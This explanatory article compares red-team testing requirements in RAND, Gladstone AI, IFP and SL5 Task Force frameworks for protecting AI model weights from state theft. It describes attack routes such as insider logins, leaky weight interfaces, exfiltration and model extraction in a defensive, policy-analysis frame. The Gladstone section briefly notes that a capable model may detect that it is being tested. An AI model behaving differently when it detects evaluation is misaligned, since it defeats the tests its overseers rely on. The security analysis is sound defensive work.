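# Red-team testing requirements in think-tank frameworks for protecting AI model weights

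## The proposals and the terms they share

Companies that develop the most capable AI models usually keep them on servers under their own control and sell access over the internet. Anyone who copied the files that hold such a model could run it without the company. Since 2023 several American policy organisations have worked out what it would take to keep those files from the most capable states, and most of them want an authorised team to test the developer's defences by attacking much as a foreign intelligence service would. They disagree about who should carry out the attacks, how often, and what a developer may claim if the attackers fail.

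### What weights are and why a state would want them

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* explains that they are attached to the connections of a neural network and that their final values determine how the model performs. A leading model's weights fill terabytes. Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of the AI developer Anthropic, told VentureBeat that protecting "that one file" took up almost half his time.

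RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report from which later proposals take much of their vocabulary, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief who has the weights avoids the data collection, the algorithmic work and the training run, as well as the developer's usage restrictions and monitoring. The thief still needs the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, and computing power to run it. Many employees know the architecture, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. The size of the weights helps the defender, since terabytes of data are harder to move unnoticed than an architecture that an engineer can memorize.

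A state has reasons to steal model weights beyond saving money. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together AI developers, data centre operators and former officials, is mainly concerned with a company close to automating AI research. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the Task Force's draft standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue that such a company would earn more from using its model internally than from selling access, and that a rival state would want either to have the model or to stop others from having it. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, worried more about misuse, for instance in developing biological weapons. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, expects the most powerful models to become priority targets for countries such as China. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a version of one of IFP's proposals, describes developers'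 weak incentives to prepare for this as a market failure, because a company that pays for protection against Chinese state hackers risks falling behind competitors that do not.

Some researchers doubt that leaked weights matter so much. VentureBeat quoted a Stanford policy brief that found little evidence that openly available weights add to the risk from closed models or older technology. Clinton and Nevo largely agreed about the models of that time but worried about later ones. The case for guarding weights against states therefore depends on the guarded model being well ahead of anything a state could download for free or build.

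### Penetration tests, red teams and adversary emulation

Penetration testing is an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses in a defined system. For example, a developer might give a contractor the addresses of the servers that answer customers' queries and two weeks to report every flaw they can find.

Red teaming is an authorised attack on an organisation's defences in pursuit of a specific goal, here the theft of model weights. For example, a developer might hire a contractor to steal a copy of the weights by any agreed means. Instead of attacking the servers, the contractor might phone an engineer, pose as the IT help desk to get the engineer's password, and log in with it. A red team needs only one route that works, so it can succeed without finding most of the system's flaws.

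Adversary emulation is red teaming that copies the methods, resources and persistence of a particular class of attacker. In the IFP essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes an example in which US intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems with zero-day exploits, break into buildings, deceive staff and start some attempts from an insider's login. A zero-day is a software vulnerability that the vendor and the wider security community do not yet know of or have not yet mitigated. Nevo's reason for using the agencies is that commercial penetration testing cannot reproduce state attackers' techniques.

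Such an exercise should imitate an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled and often state-backed attacker that pursues a chosen target over months or years. According to RAND, most APTs go on for years before anyone discovers them, but a test has to fit into much less time. A white-box test can make up some of the difference by giving the attackers the system's design and code at the start, so they need not spend months working them out. This head start is fairly realistic, because RAND advises developers to assume that a serious attacker may have studied the system for longer than the people who built it.

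AI companies also use "red teaming" for a different exercise, in which testers write prompts to find out whether a model will give dangerous answers. A model could refuse every dangerous request even if its weights were stored on a poorly protected server. Some attacks on weights also use prompts, however. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes prompts that make the surrounding software run an attacker's code, as well as model extraction and distillation, which recreate a model by querying it. Sending prompts to test for these attacks is therefore part of testing weight security.

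### RAND's classes of attack and levels of protection

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Because it classifies each operation separately, one intelligence service can appear in two classes. Its routine operations count as OC4, and those its government gives top priority count as OC5. Each class includes the capacities of all the classes below it. RAND (2024) also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the operations that a system at each level should thwart.

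| Operation | People | Time and maximum budget | Infrastructure and access at the start | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, $1,000 | None | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access to the target | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
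| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months, $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; only the insider has access | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and related work | One year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
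| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years, $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades; the same state resources | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states. SL4 should stop operations that are routine for a large intelligence service, of which the leading cyber nations can run more than 100 a year. SL5 concerns the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. An OC5 operation has ten times as many people as an OC4 operation and up to a hundred times the money, and its staff can tailor their research to a single target. A budget of a billion dollars still understates the difference, because it covers only the operation itself. A state that already has zero-days, communications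 taps and well-placed agents can use them at little extra cost.

RAND's estimates of what each class can do show more clearly how OC4 and OC5 differ. With help from the experts it interviewed, RAND scored 38 methods of attack from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent), generally assuming that the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection. Finding and exploiting individual zero-days scores 5 for both classes. Getting digital access to an air-gapped network, one with no outside connection, scores 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, as does an armed break-in. Placing an agent among the company's new hires scores 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Six methods differ by two points between the classes, and five of the six rely on physical entry or on influence over people and organisations. The scores are rough averages, and RAND's experts agreed much less about OC4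 and OC5 than about the lower classes. The scores still suggest that adding only better hackers to an OC4 exercise would miss much of what distinguishes an OC5 operation.

The scale has a limit that a developer might overlook. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government trying to copy the weights unnoticed. A company faces a harder problem if its own government is willing to use its domestic powers against the company.

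For each level, RAND also describes a benchmark, a list of measures that experts estimated to be the minimum for reaching it. A level is defined by the security achieved, and RAND intended the benchmark as a suggested way to get there, not a complete standard. RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each believed to hold even if every other defence has failed. At SL5 it also wants all weights not in production use to be kept on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to achieve it by 2028 or 2029.

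The wording of the levels affects what a test can prove. A claim of nation-state resistance means that a system would probably defeat a theft attempt by a highly capable state. RAND's definition of SL4 supports a claim of that strength for most standard operations, which an SL4 system "can likely" thwart. For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations, which is a much weaker claim. Later descriptions of SL5 omit some of these qualifiers. Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, without "most" and "be claimed". *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's description of the project, refers to security "capable of withstanding operations from the most capable nation-state actors".

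### The documents in order of date

- 2023: Nevo and four co-authors publish RAND's interim report on securing model weights.
- 26 February 2024: Gladstone AI, a small advisory firm, completes its action plan for the US State Department, Harris, Harris and Beall's *Defense in Depth* (2024).
- May 2024: RAND publishes the final report, which RAND's newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024) announces on the 30th.
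- May 2024: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contributes to that report through Josh Wallin, one of its two peer reviewers.
- 2024 and 2025: IFP publishes *Compute in America*, a series on building AI data centres that ends with IFP's *Special Compute Zones*.
- 2025: Gladstone AI follows its action plan with *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025).
- 2025: IFP publishes Nevo's essay on a national programme to reach SL5.
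- 2025: RAND turns to enforcement in Mitch, Malone and colleagues' *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025).
- 25 February 2026: a further think tank compares existing standards with the needs of AI data centres in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026).
- March 2026: the SL5 Task Force, founded a year earlier, issues version 0.1 of its draft standard.

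These documents differ in standing and audience. The State Department commissioned Gladstone's plan in November 2022, as GZERO Media reported in *Avoiding extinction*, but the title page carries a notice that the plan's views do not reflect the department's. RAND wrote for security teams and policymakers. The Task Force listed controls for engineers to build, concentrating on those that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips.

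The groups are also not independent of one another, so when RAND, IFP and the Task Force describe the attacker in the same words, they are mostly repeating one estimate. Nevo is the first author of both RAND reports on weights and the sole author of IFP's essay on SL5. The Task Force's acknowledgements include three security executives whom RAND thanked for their ideas in 2024: Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina (formerly of Google DeepMind) and Phil Venables (formerly of Google Cloud).

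The proposals disagree more about testing, starting with who should carry out the attack. RAND would have the developer hire outside specialists, whereas Nevo's essay for IFP assigns the work to government agencies. Nevo asks for an exercise every quarter, but a developer changes its systems between exercises. The hardest question is what a pass shows. If a red team fails to steal the weights, the developer learns only that those people failed with the access and the weeks they had. A claim about SL5 concerns an attack by 1,000 people working for years, so the developer needs a further argument to support that claim from the test result.

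## RAND: outside experts hired by the developer

RAND makes the developer responsible for testing its own defences, using both its security team and specialists hired from outside. The report leaves out government red teams because it covers only what AI companies can do themselves, not because RAND considers private teams better. Nevo later called for government teams.

RAND based the tests on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It combined their suggestions with existing guidance and sorted the measures into levels over several rounds of comment. The final report has 38 methods of attack that the tests have to cover, and VentureBeat reported that the 2023 interim report had about 40. RAND did not study whether companies that ran such tests lost fewer secrets than other companies.

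### From a yearly review to a hired attack team

At SL1, which should keep out amateurs, the developer's security team looks for flaws in the system at least once a year. The team may be one person.

RAND first calls for outside testers at SL2, where an accredited third-party organisation reviews the system and carries out a penetration test before anyone considers it secure. RAND does not name the accreditation. The developer also runs a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and its security team sends staff fake phishing messages to find out who needs more training. SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a company could complete all the SL2 tests without learning what a disgruntled engineer could take.

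The largest change comes at SL3. From here on RAND tells developers to assume that an attacker has some advantage they did not expect, such as a zero-day or an accomplice on the staff. The security team now carries out penetration tests continuously, and somebody also tests the locks, guards and buildings. In addition the developer hires a red team, on these terms:

- **Skill.** The team must be able to simulate an attacker of the relevant class. RAND expects that members will often have worked in places such as Google's Project Zero, a group that hunts for zero-days, and that they will know how APTs operate.
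- **Money.** The team gets enough funding to carry out complicated attacks.
- **Information.** The team sees the system's design and code, which makes this a white-box test.
- **Logins.** The team gets employee credentials, so that it can act as an insider.
- **Further access.** The team can have any other access or information it asks for, if that lets it test another part of the system.
- **Focus.** The team pays special attention to the interface to the weights and to the system that checks users' identities.

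The interface deserves this attention because at SL3 even authorised researchers should use the weights only through approved software that makes copying difficult. Such software can still leak the weights through functions that look harmless. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight when a user specifies its position. An engineer could run it repeatedly until they had copied the whole model. RAND also describes code that lets an engineer run the model with any loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors, and see the result. The engineer could choose formulas whose results reveal the weights. A tester who is given an engineer's login and the source code can look for such functions on the first day, without having to break in first.

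RAND does not say whose login the testers should get. Under its SL3 limits, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with restricted output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Testers who start from one of those 20 accounts test the defences much harder than testers who start from an account in the sales department. Testers may ask for any access that serves the test, so a good team would presumably ask for an account that can copy the weights.

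### Tests added against states

At SL4, RAND raises the requirements for the hired team. Besides experience with APTs, the team needs a "proven track record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services". That wording is loose and could include someone who has spent years catching foreign spies but has never planned an operation like theirs.

At this level, the weights sit in what RAND calls a protected setup, which can range from one server to a whole data centre and has a few closely managed connections to the outside. RAND recommends red-team attacks on the setup's physical security and ongoing research into new ways of attacking the weight interface.

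Two further SL4 tests start inside the protected setup. In the automated test, the developer plants software there that keeps trying to copy itself and to contact a machine on the internet. If that machine ever receives a message, the isolation has a leak. Some practitioners call this blue-dye testing. In the manual test, people start at the server that holds the weights and look for inventive ways to get information out, and the developer then closes the routes they find. Both tests show whether an intruder who had already reached the weights could get them out, which matters because a state may well find a way in that no tester thought of.

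RAND also gives figures that could help in judging a manual attempt, although it does not offer them for that purpose. At SL4, hardware should limit the total data leaving the protected setup in a year to a small fraction of the size of the weights, such as 5 percent, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. But a thief may not need the complete file, because a copy that keeps only four bits of each weight may still perform well, and for some models even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers setting such limits to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size. On that assumption, testers who got 100 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model out of the building should report that they stole the model.

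For SL5, RAND adds one item under red teaming, a dedicated team of top talent that searches for new zero-days and other flaws that might affect the system. Without such a search, a flaw can remain useful to an attacker for a long time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that, on average, 6.9 years pass between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and its public disclosure by someone else.

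Searching for zero-days makes sense, but it does little to test physical entry or influence over people and organisations, the threats that mainly set OC5 operations apart. At SL5, RAND adds protections against these threats but no new tests. The protections are several armed guards at all times, a ban on working with the system alone, and personal security for executives and others who handle sensitive material. No test at any level requires anyone to try to get an agent hired or to put pressure on the company through an investor, though a well-funded red team might think of doing so.

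### The full list for an SL5 system

Each of RAND's levels includes all the measures of the levels below it, so a developer aiming for SL5 would have to carry out every test in this table.

| Test | First required at | Who carries it out | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review for flaws | SL1 | Developer's security team | At least once a year |
| Phishing attempts and similar drills on staff | SL2 | Developer's security team | Unspecified |
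| External review and penetration test | SL2 | Accredited third party | Before the system counts as secure |
| Bug-bounty and vulnerability-discovery programmes | SL2 | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Penetration testing, especially of the weight interface | SL3 | Developer's security team | Continuously |
| Penetration testing of physical access and buildings | SL3 | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Red teaming with design, code and employee logins | SL3 | Elite external team, from SL4 with a record against foreign intelligence services | Unspecified |
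| Separate test of each independent security layer | SL3 (two layers), SL4 (four), SL5 (eight) | Whoever reviews or red-teams the system | At each review |
| Research and red teaming on the weight interface | SL4 | Unspecified | Ongoing |
| Physical red teaming of the protected setup | SL4 | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Automated attempts to get data out | SL4 | Software planted in the protected setup | Continually |
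| Manual attempts to get data out | SL4 | A team, otherwise unspecified | Unspecified |
| Integrity testing of employees | SL4 | Unspecified | Occasionally |
| Search for zero-days and other crucial flaws | SL5 | Dedicated team of top talent | Unspecified |

Thirteen of the 14 tests RAND lists at SL5 already appear at SL4. An SL5 developer tests twice as many layers and searches for zero-days, but otherwise runs the same programme as an SL4 developer, who expects only routine state operations. Most of what RAND adds at SL5 is stronger defences, such as complete isolation of the network that holds the weights.

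Two of RAND's requirements conflict, and RAND does not resolve the conflict. SL3 allows the external team whatever access it needs, while SL4 adds a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or the protected setup. Because the levels are cumulative, a developer at SL4 or SL5 would have to follow both rules. It could have its own employees run the tests that start at the server and have the contractor attack a replica containing worthless weights, but a replica would not reproduce every mistake made in building the real system.

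From SL3 on, RAND also wants any supplier who could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. This includes a red-team contractor who holds the design, the code and a list of weaknesses, and who is therefore a good target for an intelligence service targeting the developer. On a strict reading, a contractor working for an SL5 developer would need something like SL5 security for its own offices, computers and staff, and that level of security was not yet achievable in 2024.

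### One broken layer counts as a failure

RAND's strictest testing requirement concerns the independent security layers. RAND wants every review of the system, including red-team exercises, to test each layer separately. If one layer fails, the developer must treat the security of the whole system as having failed.

Suppose two of a developer's defences are hardware that lets data leave the protected setup only very slowly and encryption that keeps the weights unreadable outside a secure chip. The developer tests the slow connection by giving the testers a working decryption key, as if someone had already broken the encryption, and asking whether they can get enough data out. It tests the encryption by giving them a full copy of the encrypted files and asking whether they can read them. The system fails if the testers succeed at either task, even though stealing the model would require both.

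If a red team broke through seven defences and was stopped by the eighth, the company could report a success in an ordinary exercise, but under RAND's rule it would have seven failures to repair. The rule is this strict because a state may have a zero-day for any particular layer, and no test can show which one. This is also why the number of layers doubles at SL4 and again at SL5. RAND allows for an occasional zero-day at SL3, many at SL4, and at SL5 attackers who can produce zero-days and unexpected solutions at a high pace.

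The rule makes testing more laborious because an SL5 developer must run at least eight tests and, for each one, disable the other seven layers or give the testers a way around them. Doing this on a working system would leave real weights protected by a single layer while skilled attackers tried to break it, so the developer would probably need a separate copy of the system for testing. RAND also does not say what qualifies as a layer, so a company could count a guard and the door behind the guard as two. Separate tests would not reveal that one bribed manager could get an intruder past both.

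### The people behind the tests

The developer's security team does much of this work, and RAND describes that team more precisely than the contractor. At SL2 the developer needs qualified people on call at all hours, who may be employees or contractors. At SL3 the security team should have at least two dozen members or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, and at least one member should have hands-on experience with APTs run by capable states, in attack or defence. At SL4 the team should have about 100 members or more. At least ten need such experience, covering both attack and defence, and a significant number should be able to find zero-days of worldwide importance. RAND gives no higher figure for SL5.

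Because of the percentage, a company with 2,000 employees already needs a security team of 100 at SL3. For any larger company, SL4 does not require more people, only more demanding experience. That experience may be harder to find than the headcount, since few people outside government have carried out attacks the way a state does.

RAND doesn't specify a size or budget for the hired red team, so "substantial funding" could mean $200,000 or $20 million. The headcounts and budgets in RAND's classes of attack would have been a natural scale to use. RAND says the red team should be able to simulate an attacker with the relevant capabilities, but it does not ask the developer to spend close to what the attacker would. A developer could therefore hire five excellent people for a month and still meet the description.

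One SL4 measure makes the company more likely to act on test findings. It gives the security team a veto over decisions about networks, products and the working environment that might weaken security, and RAND specifies that the veto should exist in practice as well as on paper. A team that discovers a leaking interface can insist on closing it, even if researchers find it convenient.

### What RAND leaves to the developer

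RAND sets no interval for red-team exercises, though it suggests intervals for other measures. At SL3, staff check the premises for intruders about every hour and for unauthorised devices about every month, install critical security updates on personal devices within two days, and screen everyone with access to the weights every six months. At SL5, they inspect the devices on the isolated network about once a week. But a developer that hired an elite red team once, three years ago, could say it had followed the advice. The continuous penetration tests would cover some of the changes since then, although the people running them would be testing defences their own colleagues had built.

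RAND also does not set a pass mark. Its rule about layers defines failure, but does not say how long a layer must withstand attack or against how many people. The external test at SL2 must take place before the system counts as secure, but no particular result is required. RAND also says little about what must follow a failed test. The developer should close any exit that the manual tests reveal, and should report severe breaches, or suspected ones, to law enforcement. A red team's success is not a breach of that kind, so the company can keep the result to itself and go on training and selling the model.

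RAND gives government a role in several of the higher-level measures, but not in carrying out red-team testing. At SL4, RAND hopes counterintelligence agencies will help monitor people with direct access to the weights. At SL5, it suggests that the national security community could recommend trustworthy hardware and software suppliers, advise on tamper-proof enclosures, and supply the full specifications for protecting top-secret material. RAND does not say whether the help developers would probably need for SL5 should include testing.

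Some of this vagueness is deliberate. RAND wanted its benchmarks to inform a security team's decisions, not to replace them or serve as a compliance regime. This applies even where RAND borrows from government standards that involve formal assessment. For example, an SL4 developer should match the controls required at the strictest level of FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, but does not need the certificate. RAND worried that a rigid list would distract a company from its particular needs, though it also recognised that a company could follow a flexible framework faithfully and remain insecure.

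For testing, the second danger seems greater. RAND specifies exactly what the hired attackers may see and access, and that advice is hard to improve on. But it lets the developer decide how long they work, how much they cost and what result is good enough. A company in a hurry has the most reason to be lenient with itself on those decisions, so an outsider who hears that a developer "red-teams to SL4" learns something about the method but very little about the result.

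Nobody could have run the full SL5 programme in 2024, because parts of the system it would test did not exist. For models in commercial use, RAND wanted the weights kept inside special hardware that could run and fine-tune a model but never output its weights, and it knew of no such device. Its experts also disagreed deeply about what SL4 and SL5 require. A developer could still have begun with the tests that need no new hardware, such as checking whether planted software can reach the internet.

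### RAND's later report on algorithmic insights

In July 2026 RAND extended the framework from weights to algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. One example is a more efficient way to train a model. Such insights are hard to guard because a researcher can give one away in a short conversation. The report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attack. Each level includes the measures for weights at the corresponding level, so all the tests described above also apply here, and the report adds a few more.

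At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add random spot checks of employees who handle important insights. These checks cover their workspaces, devices and treatment of sensitive documents. The developer also selects some of its most sensitive devices from time to time for a thorough inspection, which can include taking them apart to look for hidden radios or for keyloggers, which record what someone types.

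The main addition comes at ISL4, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want an independent assessment and red-team exercises for every compartment. Compartments are groups of secrets that the company keeps apart so that no single employee knows them all. In their example, an imaginary company keeps an efficient training method in a compartment called ALPINE and its work on selecting training data in another called SUMMIT. At ISL4 the two use entirely separate encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every SUMMIT server should learn nothing about ALPINE. A red team could test this by starting with full control of SUMMIT and trying to read ALPINE's files.

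When testing the protection of weights, testers attack one layer as if the others had already failed, while for insights they start in one compartment and try to reach the next. The amount of testing for insights therefore grows with the number of compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are also clearer than the 2024 report about what follows a bad result. The developer documents and ranks the findings, tracks the repairs, and has the compartment reassessed to make sure the repairs work. The 2024 report has no general requirement for a second test, though one would be easy to apply to weights.

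The added tests still do little about human intelligence gathering, which the 20 specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked as their top concern. This includes employees letting something slip at a conference or a party. The spot checks show whether people lock away their papers, but not whether a researcher would explain a training method to a friendly stranger who claimed to be a fellow academic. The closest test is the "canary trap" at ISL4, which can help identify who leaked a secret, but only after the leak. The company embeds slightly different versions of the secret and watches for one of them to turn up outside.

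ISL5 adds no new test. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say how often the assessments should happen, and they do not propose a government team to carry them out. They repeat RAND's warning against using the benchmarks as a compliance checklist.

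## Gladstone AI: the 2024 action plan and its 2025 sequel

RAND's advice leaves a developer free to skip a test or ignore its result. In 2024 Gladstone AI proposed limiting that freedom by requiring companies with the most advanced models to apply to a government agency for a licence. The firm's second report, published in April 2025, focuses on who should do the testing. It recommends that people who have carried out sabotage and hacking operations for states help test data centres and AI companies.

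### Who asked for the plan

The State Department commissioned *Defense in Depth* in October 2022, according to Gladstone's announcement, which is reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*. GZERO Media gave the date as November. Gladstone was then a year-old firm of four people. Over thirteen months, Harris and colleagues spoke with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, staff of cloud companies, security experts and contacts, some of them informal, at the leading AI developers. The department also funded a companion survey, Harris, Harris and Beall's *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (2023).

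According to the notice on its title page, the plan gives only its authors' views, so its commissioning is not evidence that the government favoured the licensing scheme. Harris and colleagues warn that some of their recommendations may be flawed and say that experts should vet them.

### What insiders said about security

Gladstone's case for government involvement rests largely on interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies. *America's Superintelligence Project*, the 2025 report by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, repeats the main allegations from the first investigation. Insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models and that executives at some companies had shut down calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying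 on everything the company did.

For the 2025 report, the brothers interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. One of them, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had known of several critical vulnerabilities, including one that could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. He later learned of another flaw, which red teamers had found and recorded in the company's internal documents and Slack channels. He believed it would have let any employee move weights off the servers undetected. He said that people had reported both problems to security staff and management, that nobody dealt with them for months, and that he still did not know whether anyone had fixed them.

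If this account is accurate, the red team did its job, but the company failed to act on the findings. It needed a deadline for repairs and someone with the power to enforce it. A more skilled team or more frequent exercises would not have helped.

But the account comes from one anonymous person, and the brothers have blacked out part of the technical description. They give no date for either flaw and publish no test report that an outsider could check. They say China probably knew about the flaws too, since Gladstone had heard about them. That inference is weak, because the researcher chose to speak to Gladstone and may not have spoken to anyone else.

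The wider claim of regular theft has less evidence behind it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), a section-by-section review of the 284-page plan, points out that no stolen model had turned up in public. Mowshowitz thought it very unlikely that every thief had kept quiet, and presumed that nobody had yet made a serious attempt. But a state that wanted a model for secret use would have good reason to stay silent, so the absence of public cases doesn't disprove the claim.

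Mowshowitz also complained about how the plan uses its interviews. He noted that a sceptic could assume that three alarming statements about companies' ability to control their models came from the three most worried people out of 200. He wanted to know what percentage of interviewees thought their own company was unprepared. The same question applies to the security testimony, and Gladstone has published no such figure. Mowshowitz still believed the general picture because he had heard similar things from other sources.

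The brothers report that most leading American companies improved their security somewhat after the first investigation, though not enough to stop a state attacker. They think security remains weak because most executives underestimate foreign espionage. A former OpenAI researcher disagreed, guessing that his old company's leaders fully understood the danger but did not care, since the government would at most punish them lightly, whereas slowing down could make them lose the race. A convincing red-team exercise might change an executive's mind if the brothers are right, but if the researcher is right, it would change nothing unless a bad result also carried a penalty.

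### A licence that could require tests

The 2024 plan would phase in penalties. During the first one to three years, the executive branch would impose interim safeguards on developers of advanced AI, and an interagency task force would oversee them. From about the fourth year, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to make rules and issue licences. The government would also fund the development and regular review of security standards.

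The plan's executive summary does not list red-team tests of a developer's buildings or networks, so it does not specify who would run them, how often, or what class of attacker they would simulate. It does describe an agency that could require such tests.

According to Mowshowitz, the plan sorts models into four tiers, mainly by the number of calculations used to train them. In the plan's worked example, Tier 2 begins at 10^23 operations, Tier 3 at 10^24 and Tier 4 at 10^25. A model also enters Tier 3 if it scores 70 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Harris and colleagues regard a leak of Tier 3 weights as irreversible and a possible national security risk, and consider Tier 4 models too dangerous to develop for now. Mowshowitz considers it obvious that a licence holder would have to keep others from stealing the weights.

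A licensing agency could take over the decisions that RAND leaves to the developer. It could require a red-team attack before licensing a Tier 3 training run, approve the testers, set the length of the exercise and receive the report directly. If the attack succeeded, the agency could withhold the licence until the developer closed the route the testers used and a second attempt failed. For a system already in use, it could repeat the exercise every year or after any major change.

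The plan's enforcement powers would let the agency act on a bad test result. Mowshowitz writes that in an emergency it could suspend a licence or order precautions, and that a company could later sue for its economic losses if the order proved unjustified. The plan also proposes criminal penalties for breaching licence conditions, which Mowshowitz thought might be too vague. Conditions about testing could be quite precise. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "maintain adequate security", but could easily prove that it had refused to admit an approved red team or had missed a 30-day deadline for repairs.

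Civil liability would lead developers to commission red-team tests less reliably than a legal requirement, which they could not decline. The plan would impose a duty of care on developers that includes safeguarding weights and maintaining security against unauthorised use. A company that had ignored a red team's warning would have trouble defending itself in court after a theft. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise against commissioning a red team, since a written list of unfixed flaws could become evidence.

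Another reason for such a regime to check security in practice is that theft could erase its margin of safety. Harris and colleagues measure this margin by a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train from scratch a model that equals the best current ones. Their example aims for 18 months to match GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions. A thief wouldn't have to train the model, so one successful theft could eliminate all 18 months, however well the agency controlled access to chips.

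The plan also covers tests of a model's behaviour, and Mowshowitz reports three of its warnings about them: testers cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the people running a test can manipulate the test, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested. Attack exercises have similar problems. A company can steer its contractor away from the weakest building, and guards who know testers are coming this week will be more alert than usual. For model tests, Mowshowitz proposes separating the testers from the developers and keeping the details secret and changing. An agency could do the same for attack exercises by choosing the red team itself and telling only a few people at the company the dates.

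### Objections to the licensing scheme

Critics objected most to the thresholds, which would determine how many companies had to undergo tests. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, which would put a model already on sale in the forbidden tier. He would start Tier 3 no lower than 10^25, and more likely at 10^26, and would not ban anything below 10^27. A low threshold would also spread the few elite red-teamers across companies whose models no foreign state would try to steal.

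One of the plan's authors replied in the comments on the review that all the numbers were illustrations. The author wrote that the field was changing so fast that any concrete threshold could soon be out of date, and that the plan gave the agency broad freedom to set its own rules partly for this reason. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but predicted that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway. Another commenter pointed out that as training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would gradually exempt models that need protection. Even with that freedom, the agency would have to keep revising the threshold.

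A second objection is that regulation would slow American companies and help China. According to Mowshowitz, the plan concedes that safety rules have drawbacks but argues that security rules favour American companies on balance, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. This is a good reply if testing leads to repairs, but a company that receives a certificate without fixing its flaws has lost time and can still have its weights stolen.

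Mowshowitz thought the plan should have answered what he considered the best argument against regulating AI, which is that governments are bad at it. He also wanted the plan to address the worry that large companies would come to control their regulator. A regulator under their control might accept a yearly questionnaire instead of a red-team test, or approve only contractors the companies liked. He still thought regulation was better than the alternative, though at higher thresholds.

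### Special operators in the data centre

In November 2024 the Harris brothers toured a working data centre with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The facility was worth about $2 billion, and the brothers put the cost of a fix at a few hundred thousand dollars. They redacted the method, and nobody carried out the attack, so these figures remain estimates. According to the brothers, every widely used security assessment they knew of had overlooked this threat, which suggests that people with attack experience can find weaknesses those assessments miss.

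The visit fed into the first of several recommendations on testing in *America's Superintelligence Project*. The table leaves out tests of model behaviour.

| Exercise | Who carries it out | When | Attacker it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming, penetration tests and tabletop exercises on new data centres | People with experience of state sabotage, including current and former special operators, in coordination with the US government | During design and construction | State saboteurs |
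| Red teaming and penetration tests of small prototypes | Unspecified | Before building at full size | Well-resourced states |
| Penetration testing at all leading AI companies | Private red teams alongside the National Security Agency (NSA), ideally with firms that have secured sensitive government sites | Unspecified | States, judging by the surrounding discussion |
| Search for leaks through electromagnetic signals, sound or power use | Data centre projects with intelligence agencies, AI researchers and hardware designers | From design to the end of construction | States with secret techniques |
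| Checks on a national project's decision-makers and their communications | Left as an open question | Left as an open question | Foreign agents who influence or coerce staff |

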